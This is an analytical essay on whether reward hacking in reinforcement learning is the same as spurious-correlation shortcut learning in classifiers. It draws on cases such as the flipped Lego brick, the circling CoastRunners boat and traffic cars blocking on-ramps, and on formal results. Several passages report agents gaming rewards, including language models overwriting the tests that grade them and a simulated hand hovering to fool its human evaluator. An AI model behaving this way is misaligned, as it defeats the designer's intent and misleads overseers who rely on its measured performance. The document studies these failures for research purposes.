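# How far reward exploits resemble spurious correlations, and where the comparison fails

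## Spurious features, reward exploits and the argument that they are the same

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples or from trial and error, and its designers steer it mainly by choosing what to measure. The system can do well on that measure without achieving the designers' goal. An image classifier may label its test photographs correctly by relying on the background, and a simulated robot may collect reward without doing its job. Researchers who study classifiers call the first failure reliance on a spurious correlation, or shortcut learning. Those who train agents call the second reward hacking, reward gaming or specification gaming. Since about 2020, a number of researchers have treated the two failures as one phenomenon, and some have applied remedies developed for classifiers to agents. Their view, here called the spurious-correlation account, depends on several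 claims about what a reward exploit is.

### Spurious features in classifiers

In supervised classification, the designer collects inputs, such as photographs, and gives each one its correct label, such as "cow". An algorithm then adjusts a function, called the classifier, until its outputs match the labels. The designer checks the classifier on labelled examples that were not used in training. The procedure does not specify which properties of the input the classifier should use. Any property that predicts the label will lower the error, including spurious features, which are predictive properties that the designer does not want the classifier to use.

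Cows are the usual example. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a classifier that responds to grass will get most cows right. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports the labels that a commercial image-labelling service gave to three pictures of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, it returned "water", "beach" and "seashore", but no animal. For another cow by the sea, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

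Three photographs are only anecdotal evidence, but the paper also reports an experiment with pictures of wild animals. Beery and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures from motion-triggered cameras at ten places in the American Southwest, then tested them at the same places and at nine new ones. The error rate was 19 percent at the original places and 41 percent at the new ones. When they cropped each picture to the animal, the error rates fell to 8 and 20 percent, but the rate at the new places was still more than twice as high. The scenery around the animal is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lighting and camera type also vary from place to place.

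The other often repeated case comes from medicine, where the researchers could get closer to the cause. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the films from Mount Sinai, 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 percent of those from Indiana. They scored each network by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random film with pneumonia above a random film without it. Guessing scores 0.5. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH films scored 0.931 on new films from those two systems and 0.815 on films from Indiana. A rule that used only the hospital a film came from scored 0.861 on the new Mount Sinai and NIH films.

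They then varied the strength of the correlation between hospital and pneumonia. With pneumonia in 5 percent of the training films from each hospital, the network did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar hospitals (0.739 and 0.732). With pneumonia in 9.9 percent of the films from Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent of those from NIH, the network relied more on which hospital a film came from, and its score rose to 0.899 on familiar hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

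Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital a film came from, and it was right on 99.95 percent of NIH films. Heatmaps showed it responding to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. The heatmaps came from this second network, though retellings often say that the pneumonia classifier relied on the token. The second network did not need the token, because on average about 36 of the 49 patches in an NIH film were each enough to identify the hospital.

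The token illustrates the difference between observing a value and setting it. The notation do(X = x) stands for an intervention that sets X to x from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happened to equal x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x. A token in the Mount Sinai style raises the first probability because it identifies the patient's hospital, but swapping the tokens on two films does not change either patient's lungs.

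### From non-solutions to the intended solution

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gathered these cases and many others under one name. Their working example is a set of small pictures, each of a star or a moon. In the training pictures the stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. They sort the rules that a network might learn into four levels, each one nested inside the last:

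1. All possible rules, including non-solutions. "Answer *star* if there is a white pixel" is one, and it is useless, since both shapes contain white pixels.
2. Rules that get the training pictures right. Some of these rest on accidents of the particular pictures and fail on fresh ones from the same source. Statisticians call such a fresh sample i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed.
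3. Rules that also pass the i.i.d. test. For the stars and moons there are at least three: go by shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or go by position.
4. The intended solution, which goes on working when the data differ systematically from the training data, or in the jargon are out-of-distribution (o.o.d.).

A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test and fails the o.o.d. one. I.i.d. testing cannot distinguish it from the intended solution, so Geirhos and colleagues want o.o.d. tests to become standard practice. When they trained a simple network on the stars and moons, it learned position, and did no better than random guessing once the shapes appeared elsewhere in the image. They note that a convolutional network, the type most common in image recognition, could not have learned this shortcut, because its design keeps it from using position in that way. Whether a model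 learns a shortcut therefore depends on its design as well as on the data.

Geirhos and colleagues note in the taxonomy that it is "clearly in the eye of the beholder" which of the three successful rules is the intended one. People sort stars from moons by shape and expect a machine to do the same, but nothing in the training pictures favours shape over position. Geirhos and colleagues add that for complex problems people usually can't write down the intended solution, which is why they use machine learning. The definition of a shortcut therefore includes what somebody wanted, which no dataset contains, as well as a measurable pattern of passing and failing.

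### Agents, rewards and the flipped brick

Reinforcement learning does without labels. An agent acts in an environment step by step, and a number, the reward, registers how well it is doing. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, give the standard formal picture, here with the more common letters. At time t the agent observes the state s_t of the environment and takes an action a_t. Its policy, π, is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. The environment then moves to a new state according to its dynamics, T, which give the probability of each next state after that action in that state:

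s_{t+1} ~ T(· | s_t, a_t)

The agent receives the reward r_t = R(s_t, a_t). Its return is the sum of all its rewards over time, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_t) ]

The average is over the sequences of states and actions that π and T together produce. R is the implemented reward, which the training code computes. The formula does not include the outcome the designer wanted.

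Popov and colleagues wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. When they rewarded only a finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. They therefore added smaller rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for lifting it at least three centimetres off the table, with the full 1.0 for stacking. They eventually trained policies that stacked the bricks from 95.5 percent of random starting positions, but only after several attempts at designing the reward. During these attempts, one agent held on to its brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. Another flipped the brick over, because the code calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick.

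*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) made the flipped brick a textbook case. They describe a reward that depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick. The bottom face is high when the brick sits on top of another, but also when it lies upside down on the table. They define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and by 2020 they had collected around 60 examples. They count both the reward and the training environment as part of the specification.

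An exploit here is a strategy that earns a high return under R and T as coded but does not bring about the intended outcome. In everyday use, "reward hacking" is broader. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that people also apply it to a language model that cheats on a task it has been given, for instance by overwriting the tests that check its program, whether or not any training reward encouraged this. An exploit as defined here is always relative to the reward function that trained the policy, so nobody can identify one from behaviour alone.

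Whether a solution counts as an exploit also depends partly on who is judging it. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped brick on a single spectrum with AlphaGo's move 37, which startled experts and proved pivotal in a game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Nobody expected either solution, but the designers welcomed the Go move and regretted the flip. Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to tell such solutions apart. In *AI Finds A Way*, whose 26 case histories include both triumphs and loopholes, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) likewise trace both kinds of result to the same process of optimisation.

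### Who joins the two ideas

Geirhos and colleagues made the connection in a single paragraph on agents. Their first example is a program that learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose, instead of learning to play. They write that reward functions too often contain unexpected shortcuts, which allow reward hacking. Policies that work in a simulator also often fail on a physical robot, a problem known as the reality gap. They suggest that this can be seen as shortcut learning too, because the policy has adapted to details of the simulation. Varying the colours, sizes, textures and lighting in the simulator helps to close the gap. A note in their reference list describes a well-known collection of anecdotes about misbehaving algorithms as being about "shortcut learning / reward hacking".

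Later authors also link the two, some more strongly than others. Deng and Yang (2024) start from Lilian Weng's overview of reward hacking, which calls shortcut learning in classifiers "a concept closely related to reward hacking", a weaker claim than that the two are the same. They then describe a "data-induced" form in which the training data themselves reinforce spurious features. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* goes further and presents reward exploits as an instance of shortcut learning, comparable to a network flagging scans from the hospitals with the most cancer patients. It reports experiments from 2026 in which language models trained with reinforcement learning found loopholes in four purpose-built training games. In one game, the models learned to use the style of a prompt, formal or casual, as the cue for whether to behave safely.

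*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes reward hacking in causal terms. In its most common class, "feature-level exploitation", a policy amplifies superficial traits that correlate with high scores but have no causal connection to success at the task. Its standard example is a chatbot that pads its answers because longer answers score better. The survey lists three more classes, which extend to agents that rewrite the tests used to grade them, and describes the progression to more serious forms as starting from local shortcut learning.

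The claim that reward exploits are spurious correlations is most explicit in work on reward models, which are networks that learn from human preferences to predict how good an output is and then serve as the reward. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues) attributes undeserved high rewards partly to spurious correlations learned by the reward model. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) recasts reward hacking as shortcut learning and cites image backgrounds as the precedent. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *DynaCF* (2026) make much the same argument.

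The account most naturally fits cases like the one in *Spurious Tool Use* (2026). Language-model agents were trained by reinforcement learning on prompts in which a superficial cue, like the grass in the photograph, went together with one type of task. They learned the cue and afterwards called a search tool on mathematics problems that contained it. This habit was strong when the cue matched the task in 80 percent or more of the training examples and largely absent at 70 percent or below.

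### The argument in four premises

Most of these works state the link briefly and move on to a method. Put together, their reasons make an argument with four premises:

1. An exploit correlates with success at the intended task but does not cause it.
2. An exploit is a property of the agent's inputs.
3. The correlation is in the data before learning begins.
4. The intended solution stays stable across environments, and the exploit does not.

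*Conclusion:* testing for invariance identifies exploits, and training for invariance removes them.

A relation between variables is invariant if it stays the same across a set of environments. For example, a cow's shape has the same relation to the label "cow" in a pasture as on a beach.

Premise 1 applies the causal wording of Wang and colleagues to exploits in general. In the Lego arm's case, a brick's bottom face is usually high because somebody has lifted the brick, so the height of that face correlates with progress towards a stack. Setting the height by turning the brick over, do(height = high), stacks nothing. Premise 2 locates the exploit in something that the system observes and could in principle disregard, like the grass. Premise 3 corresponds to what Geirhos and colleagues call shortcut opportunities in the dataset. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 percent of the films were pneumonia cases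 before anyone trained a network on them, and a statistician could have found the imbalance without a network. Premise 4 extends the definition of a shortcut from classifiers to agents.

The inference depends on premises 1 and 4. If only a correlation links the exploit to success, some circumstance maintains that correlation, and changing that circumstance will break it. The intended solution does not depend on the circumstance, so it should survive the change. A policy that keeps performing well across many such changes must therefore be using the intended solution, and a training method that penalises uneven performance will favour it. Premises 2 and 3 justify borrowing the existing tools, most of which search a fixed dataset for input features that a model should not rely on.

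If the argument were sound, much of the work on reward hacking could use existing methods. To look for exploits, a team would run the trained policy in altered copies of its environment, with different colours, masses, layouts or wordings, and treat a sharp fall in performance as a warning sign. The team would not need to guess the exploit in advance. Geirhos and colleagues' advice on out-of-distribution tests would apply unchanged: a test should involve a clear shift, have a well-defined intended solution, and be hard for current models.

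On this argument, developers would try to prevent reward exploits with the methods already used against spurious features. Ye and colleagues mention invariant risk minimisation and distributionally robust optimisation, two training methods that enforce consistent performance across groups of data with different spurious attributes. Roboticists already randomise their simulators. Developers could also check the training data before a run and weaken any correlation that looked strong enough to learn, as Zech and colleagues did when they equalised the pneumonia rates. If the threshold in *Spurious Tool Use* held for other cues and at other scales, developers could even use it to work out how much to weaken each correlation.

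The largest change would be in how much depends on the reward function. Krakovna and colleagues expect that specifying a task correctly will matter more as learning algorithms improve, because a stronger algorithm can find intricate solutions that a weaker one would miss. On the spurious-correlation account, a designer could also prevent exploits by varying the training environments. A reward that measured the wrong face of the brick could stay in the code, provided that the arm trained in environments varied enough that flipping the brick no longer earned reward.

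## In what sense an exploit could be called spurious

Premise 1 is that an exploit correlates with success at the intended task but does not cause it. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the usual statistical definition of a spurious correlation as one that is non-causal, meaning that it arises by chance or because a third variable drives both quantities. Their example is the tide and the brightness of the night, which rise and fall together because both follow the phase of the moon. Altering the tide would not brighten the night. On this view, the test of causation is the intervention do(X = x).

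### Causing the reward and causing the outcome

For an exploit, the result of this test depends on which effect one looks at. Let R = 1 mean that the training code pays the reward, and U = 1 that the intended outcome comes about. For the robot arm that turned its Lego brick upside down, the two probabilities are roughly:

P(R = 1 | do(flip)) ≈ 1

P(U = 1 | do(flip)) ≈ 0

The first probability is high because the flip produces the reward through the physics and the reward code alone. Anyone who took control of the arm and flipped the brick would get the reward, so the relation between the flip and the reward is not spurious in the statistical sense. The flip is an exploit because the second probability is low.

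The flip causes the reward, but grass causes neither the true answer nor the label. Putting grass under a camel does not make it a cow, so P(cow | do(grass)) = P(cow), and a careful annotator would still label the photograph "camel".

A defender of the spurious-correlation account could object that this compares a feature with a strategy. The proper counterpart of the flip would be the rule "answer *cow* whenever there is grass", and adopting that rule does cause a high score on the training photographs. The objection is correct, so shortcuts and exploits both cause their scores, but they do so in different ways. The grass rule relies on a non-causal correlation, which exists because photographers mostly found their cows on grass. The classifier's answer has no effect on whether the picture contains a cow, whereas the arm causes the state that the code rewards.

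### What correlates with success

The other half of premise 1, that the exploit correlates with success, also needs correcting. The height of the brick, which the designers chose to measure, correlates with progress, but an upside-down brick on the table doesn't predict a stack. Popov and colleagues justified their choice when describing the grasping reward, writing that a brick three centimetres above the table was "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". This assumption is sound as long as the brick stays upright.

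*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes how such assumptions fail. Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In one variant, an agent finds and changes a cause of the metric that was unobserved or constant when the designer studied the system. The brick's orientation is such a cause. The paper classes this variant as metric manipulation, in which someone sets the metric without affecting the goal, like a teacher who improves a class's results by altering the grades.

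Even the correlation between height and stacking is not spurious in the statistical sense. Placing a brick on top of another raises its bottom face, so the outcome causes the measurement. But the arm acted on the measurement, and changing an effect does not change its cause. Warming a thermometer by hand raises the reading without warming the room.

Other exploits come closer to what premise 1 describes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, length and quality correlate through a common cause, and selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the same reasoning to unit tests. Careful development yields both tests and correct code, but a language model can write passing tests without developing the code carefully.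 In both examples, the measure and the outcome are spuriously correlated in the textbook sense. The exploit still causes the reward, since padding an answer makes it longer, which raises its score. Premise 1 is therefore true of some measures, but it misdescribes how any exploit earns its reward.

### Four working meanings of "spurious"

Machine-learning researchers seldom use the word in its statistical sense, so the account might survive under one of the senses they do use. Bell and Wang searched the Semantic Scholar database for papers on spurious correlations, spurious features and shortcuts, and retrieved 713. They screened a random 200 of these and kept 49, then added 16 that they found through bibliographies. From this first sample of 65 they worked out a set of categories, which they call pragmatic frames. They then applied the categories to the other 513 papers, of which 222 proved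 usable, for a total of 287. Four frames dominated:

- **Relevance** (104 papers, 36 percent): a model should use only correlations that are relevant to the task.
- **Generalizability** (126 papers, 44 percent): it should use only correlations that hold in unseen data.
- **Human-likeness** (53 papers, 18 percent): it should use only correlations that a person would use for the same task.
- **Harmfulness** (80 papers, 28 percent): it should not use correlations that do social or ethical harm.

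Only 12 papers, or 4 percent, used a causal definition. Bell and Wang coded a paper under every frame it used, so the four counts add up to 363, more than the number of papers, and the percentages sum to more than 100. The literature they sampled is also mainly about predictors, and they expect that work on agents may bring frames they did not find.

Many papers use several frames at once, but the frames can conflict in a particular case. Zech and colleagues mention a network meant to detect a collapsed lung. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, which shows up clearly on the X-ray, so the network may learn to detect drains. That correlation may hold in every hospital, which satisfies generalizability. But it is useless for finding untreated patients, and missing them would be harmful.

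The table applies the causal definition and the four frames to the flipped brick, the metal token on the X-rays and AlphaGo's move 37.

| Meaning | Lego flip | Metal token | Move 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, for the training signal | Not spurious: it triggers the reward | Spurious: it does not affect the label | Not spurious: it helped to win |
| Causal, for the intended outcome | Non-causal: it stacks nothing | Spurious: it does not affect the lungs | Not spurious: winning was the aim |
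| Relevance | Spurious, given the intended task | Spurious | Not spurious |
| Generalizability | Not spurious while the code and physics stay the same | Spurious at hospitals with other habits | Not spurious: players adopted the idea |
| Human-likeness | Spurious: nobody stacks bricks this way | Spurious: no doctor diagnoses by it | Spurious in 2016 |
| Harmfulness | Not spurious: no harm in a simulator | Spurious if it leads to missed diagnoses | Not spurious |

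The token is spurious on every row, so readers cannot use it to tell which meaning a writer has in mind. Bell and Wang use it to introduce their four frames.

Move 37 separates the meanings better. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, explains that Go players learn to play a "shoulder hit" on the third or fourth line of the board. AlphaGo played one on the fifth, and some players thought that the person placing its stones had made a mistake. By the standard of human practice, the move was as deviant as the flipped brick. But in Go the reward for winning and the designers' aim coincide, so a move that brings about R also brings about U. One game cannot show how much the move itself contributed, and Silver had a stake in the result. There is better evidence from later play. Silver reports that the idea is now part of Go knowledge, and his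 colleague Marc Lanctot cites a 2023 study that found human play had improved through such moves. The same move therefore no longer counts as deviant under the human-likeness frame, as it did in 2016.

The relevance frame is the only one that classifies the flip and the token as spurious but not move 37. Under generalizability, the most common frame and the basis of most tests for shortcuts, the flip is not spurious. Relevance leads to the expected classifications because it depends on what the designer meant the system to do. Someone who thought the task was to raise the brick's bottom face would consider the flip relevant.

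### Spurious relative to the intended outcome

This suggests the best defence of the account. If the meaning of "spurious" depends on the designer's intention even for classifiers, it can for agents too. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is less a property of the data than a relation between the data and the researcher's expectations. Similarly, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a feature as spurious relative to a task. Waterbirds live near water, so the correlation between bird and background exists in nature as well as in the photographs, but it counts as spurious because the task is to recognise the bird. A defender of the account can therefore accept that exploits cause R and still call them spurious relative to U.

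Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, provide the mathematics for such a defence, though they write about reward hacking and not about spurious features. They start from a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving. An implemented reward R is a reasonable proxy if its correlation r with the true reward U is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Here U is a number that measures the intended outcome. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for R earns less true reward than the base policy does:

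J(π, U) < J(π_base, U)

J(π, U) is the expected return of policy π under reward function U. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars help regulate a larger number of human drivers. The true reward U is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy R is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The cars trained on R raised the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never arrived. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. In four other environments, Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated under the base policy, and that the true reward dropped once they optimised the proxy.

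This is a better account of exploits than premise 1 as first stated, because it identifies the unreliable correlation as the one between R and U. But it loses the method that the word "spurious" was supposed to bring with it. Calculating r, or seeing it break down, requires values of U. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proposes, as a basic check, testing whether the goal and the proxy stay correlated as the proxy rises, which also requires measurements of the goal. The usual training log contains states, actions and R, but not U. Wang and colleagues accordingly define the true objective of a language model as unobserved.

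Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove how little such a log can reveal. Suppose that each state s has a true reward U(s) between 0 and 1, and that a corruption function C_s turns it into the reward the agent observes:

R(s) = C_s(U(s))

Now imagine a second world in which every true reward is reversed, U′(s) = 1 − U(s), and the corruption function reverses it back before doing its work, C′_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The observed reward in the second world is:

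C′_s(U′(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − U(s))) = C_s(U(s)) = R(s)

The two worlds produce the same observations with the same probabilities, although what is good in one is bad in the other. Any statistic of the states, actions and rewards therefore has the same distribution in both, no matter how many environments are logged. An agent also can't protect itself by avoiding suspiciously high rewards. Everitt and colleagues imagine a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. As far as the robot can tell, either the shower reward or the reward for baking cakes might be false.

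The theorem allows every possible kind of corruption, and Everitt and colleagues say that the result is not surprising. They also show that milder assumptions may not be enough. Even if the agent knows that only a few states are corrupt, can move freely and can find high true rewards in many places, it does almost as badly as possible in some sets of possible worlds. This holds whether the agent maximises the observed reward or treats it only as evidence about the true reward.

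The labels on a classifier's training pictures record whether each animal is a cow, even though the pictures don't settle whether to go by shape or by background. When Zech and colleagues tested their network on films from Indiana, they could see its score fall because those films had pneumonia labels too. Running the arm at another table only yields more values of R. The difference is one of degree, because labels can also be wrong. In a test, the program that labelled the Mount Sinai films from doctors' reports recognised 34 of 41 pneumonia reports.

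### When some measurements of the outcome exist

In practice, designers often have some information about U, as in the Lego experiment. All three composite rewards that Popov and colleagues describe included a component for finishing the stack. A log of each component would have shown that the arm kept collecting the grasping reward and never the stacking reward. A simple statistic of the training signal could have exposed this exploit, so the claim that no statistic can is too strong as a general rule. But this would have worked only because one component measured the outcome and somebody knew which one. If the reward had depended only on the brick's height, as in Krakovna and colleagues' version, the log would have contained no such clue.

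Everitt and colleagues work out how much additional information is enough. Their smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state gives corrupt readings. An ordinary agent observes only the reward of the state it is in. If it observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). If the agent can instead learn about both rewards from either state, and gets (0, 1) each time, then (0, 1) must be right, because any other pair would require both states to be corrupt. In general, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true rewards if it can check each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, the majority reading is correct.

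This works for faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the agent is. It would not help with a formula that refers to the wrong point on a brick, because every reading that used the formula would repeat the mistake. Human judgement is a more independent check, but an agent can exploit it too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the human evaluator thought it had succeeded.

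A designer can also replace measurements of U with an assumption about it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

[J(π, U) − J(π_base, U)] / σ_U ≥ (1/r) · ( [J(π, R) − J(π_base, R)] / σ_R − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

The σ terms are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The χ² term measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy in the states it visits and the actions it takes there. One method based on the bound is to train on R minus a penalty for that departure. In the traffic simulator, this raised the true reward above the base policy's, to about −1,150, close to the −930 from training on U itself. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same idea and trains a policy against all the proxies that correlate sufficiently with the true reward.

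These results show that a designer can limit exploits without first identifying them. But the right size of the penalty depends on r, and therefore on U. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalties and reported the best of each type, which they could do because their simulators also calculate the true reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) likewise uses an environment with a known gap between the two rewards, so the effect of a remedy can be measured exactly. For their language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues had no true reward and used a larger reward model instead. They did not train a policy directly on that model because they found a policy could exploit it too.

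The penalty also differs from the methods suggested by the spurious-correlation account, which identify a feature and remove it. The penalty discourages whatever the base policy rarely does, even when the result is good. If the base policy were ordinary human play, the penalty would have counted against AlphaGo's move 37.

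## Where the flaw sits: inputs, reward functions or environment dynamics

Removing a feature can stop an exploit only if the exploit depends on that feature. Premise 2 assumes that it does, because it places exploits in the agent's inputs, like the grass in the photograph. For classifiers the assumption is true by definition. Let c be the cow in a picture and b the background. A classifier f relies on the background if, for some cow and some pair of backgrounds,

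f(c, b) ≠ f(c, b′)

A classifier's reliance on the background is a property of f, and anyone with the classifier and some pictures can check it by swapping backgrounds. A strategy is an exploit if it earns a high return under the reward R and the dynamics T as coded but does not bring about the intended outcome. Neither condition refers to what the agent observes.

### A race and a loop

Consider a boat race that lasts at most 100 steps. Reaching the finish takes 40 steps, pays 10 and ends the race. Beside the start is a target that pays 1 whenever the boat hits it and then reappears, so a boat that goes round in a tight circle hits it every second step. With no discounting, three strategies compare as follows:

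| Strategy | Return |
|---|---|
| Race straight to the finish | 10 |
| Circle for 60 steps, then race to the finish | 30 + 10 = 40 |
| Circle for all 100 steps | 50 |

The designer wanted a race, so circling is an exploit. It is also the best strategy available.

Suppose the designer suspects a spurious feature and gives every training race new colours and a new background. The boat's observation is now o_t = (s_t, b_t), where s_t is the state of the race and b_t is random decoration. T and R depend only on s_t, so a policy that uses only s_t earns the same return whatever the decoration. The loop is still worth 50 and the finish 10. A boat that had learned to find the target by its red paint would do badly at first. With more training, it would learn to find the target by position instead, but it would still exploit the loop because circling earns the highest return.

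Even if the designer removed every input, a policy that always steered hard left would still earn 50, provided that this kept the boat circling. A classifier without inputs can only give every picture the same answer. Policies with almost no input can also succeed outside toy examples. *SMACv2* (2022) reports that a policy given only the current time step won a non-trivial share of its battles in many scenarios of a StarCraft benchmark. Those wins were legitimate, but they show that a strategy can earn reward without using any observation that could mislead it.

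Raising the prize for finishing would not produce a proper race either. With a prize of 21, the best strategy is to circle for 60 steps and then finish, for a total of 51. Without discounting, racing straight to the finish is never the best strategy, however large the prize, because circling first adds 30. The designer has to change how the target gives reward or how it reappears.

### Equal scores and higher scores

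In Geirhos and colleagues' stars-and-moons example, the intended rule, based on shape, classified the training pictures correctly, and so did the shortcuts based on white pixels and position. The network's design determined which rule it learned.

Shortcuts sometimes raise the training score. When Zech and colleagues made pneumonia much more common at one hospital than at the other, their network scored higher on films from familiar hospitals. But knowing the hospital helped only because pneumonia is hard to recognise on an X-ray. As long as the labels are right, a classifier that always gave the correct diagnosis would have a perfect score, and no shortcut could beat it. In the boat race, by contrast, a perfect racer earns 10 and a boat that never finishes earns 50. Getting better at racing does not close that gap, because the reward itself is wrong.

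An exploit can also earn as much reward as the intended strategy with less effort. The cleaning gridworld mentioned earlier is a five-by-five floor with four patches of dirt and a bin. The agent can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. A simple sensor rewards the agent for every cell that doesn't look dirty, whereas the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* first compares two hand-written policies over 20 random layouts. The policy that covers dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor's reward and 0 on the true reward, while the policy that delivers dirt to the bin scored 23.9 and 3.6. Covering a patch takes one action, but a delivery requires picking up the dirt, travelling to the bin and dropping it.

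A network trained on the sensor's reward learned to cover dirt and delivered none. The flaw was in the sensor that computed the reward, which could not tell covered dirt from clean floor. The network's input did distinguish them, because it listed the condition of every cell. The fix kept the same inputs and subtracted 2 from the reward for each patch the agent covered, and for any dirt it was still carrying at the end. With this change and some demonstrations of honest cleaning, the final policy covered no dirt and delivered two of the four patches.

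The nearest equivalent in supervised learning is a systematically wrong label. If annotators label all 100 calves in a set of 1,000 animal photographs as dogs, a classifier that names every animal correctly gets 900 right by the labels, while one that calls calves dogs gets all 1,000. Held-out photographs labelled by the same annotators would also favour the second classifier, and new backgrounds would change neither score, so someone has to correct the labels. Krakovna and colleagues similarly attribute specification gaming in agents to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. The analogy is limited because a mislabelled photograph counts once in each pass through the data, whereas the boat can hit its target fifty times in one race.

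### A definition without inputs

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave what they call the first formal definition of reward hacking. It concerns a pair of reward functions, here the implemented reward R and the true reward U. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies Π, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

J(π, R) < J(π′, R) and J(π, U) > J(π′, U)

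Switching from π to π′ raises the implemented return and lowers the true one. For example, if π races the boat and π′ circles, the implemented return rises from 10 to 50, while the true return U falls from 1 (the boat finishes) to 0 (it doesn't).

The environment in this definition consists of states, actions, dynamics, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor. It has no input features, and policies map states directly to actions. An agent with complete and accurate information can therefore still hack its reward. Inputs could matter only through the policy set Π, because an agent's sensors limit the policies it can follow. Disabling the Lego arm's sensors might stop it from flipping the brick, but would probably stop it from stacking too.

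Skalse and colleagues give the example of a household robot with three rooms to clean, where the true reward is 1 for each room. If the designer rewards only cleaning the attic, the pair of true and implemented rewards is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen by 1 to 0 on the implemented reward but loses by 1 to 2 on the true one. If the designer rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the pair is not hackable, although the implemented reward still omits the kitchen. The paper calls these omissions "overlooking rewarding features", where the features are rooms that should earn reward, not things the robot perceives. Leaving out a feature that should count is the opposite of a classifier's shortcut, which relies on a feature the classifier should ignore.

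A further formula shows how R and T combine. The visit count F^π(s, a) is the expected number of times, with any discounting, that policy π takes action a in state s. The return is then

J(π, R) = Σ_{s,a} R(s, a) · F^π(s, a)

The agent receives a reward of 10 for its one visit to the finish and a reward of 1 for each of fifty visits in the loop, so the loop contributes 50 in total. The reward function sets the reward per visit, while the dynamics determine how many visits a policy can make. A small reward can therefore dominate the total if the environment allows the agent to collect it repeatedly.

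Because the return is linear in these counts, Skalse and colleagues can prove that if Π contains every policy, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are always hackable unless one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies in the same order. This guarantees only that the two reward functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, not that training will move from one policy to the other. They acknowledge that the definition of hackability is conservative, but it remains in use, often with a smaller Π. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition canonical and, in one proof, applies it to just two policies, the best one under the current reward and a reference policy.

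### Rewards that paid for the wrong thing

The toy race is modelled on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), players score by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing round the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The trained boat found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20 percent above human players' and higher than a boat could achieve by completing the course normally.

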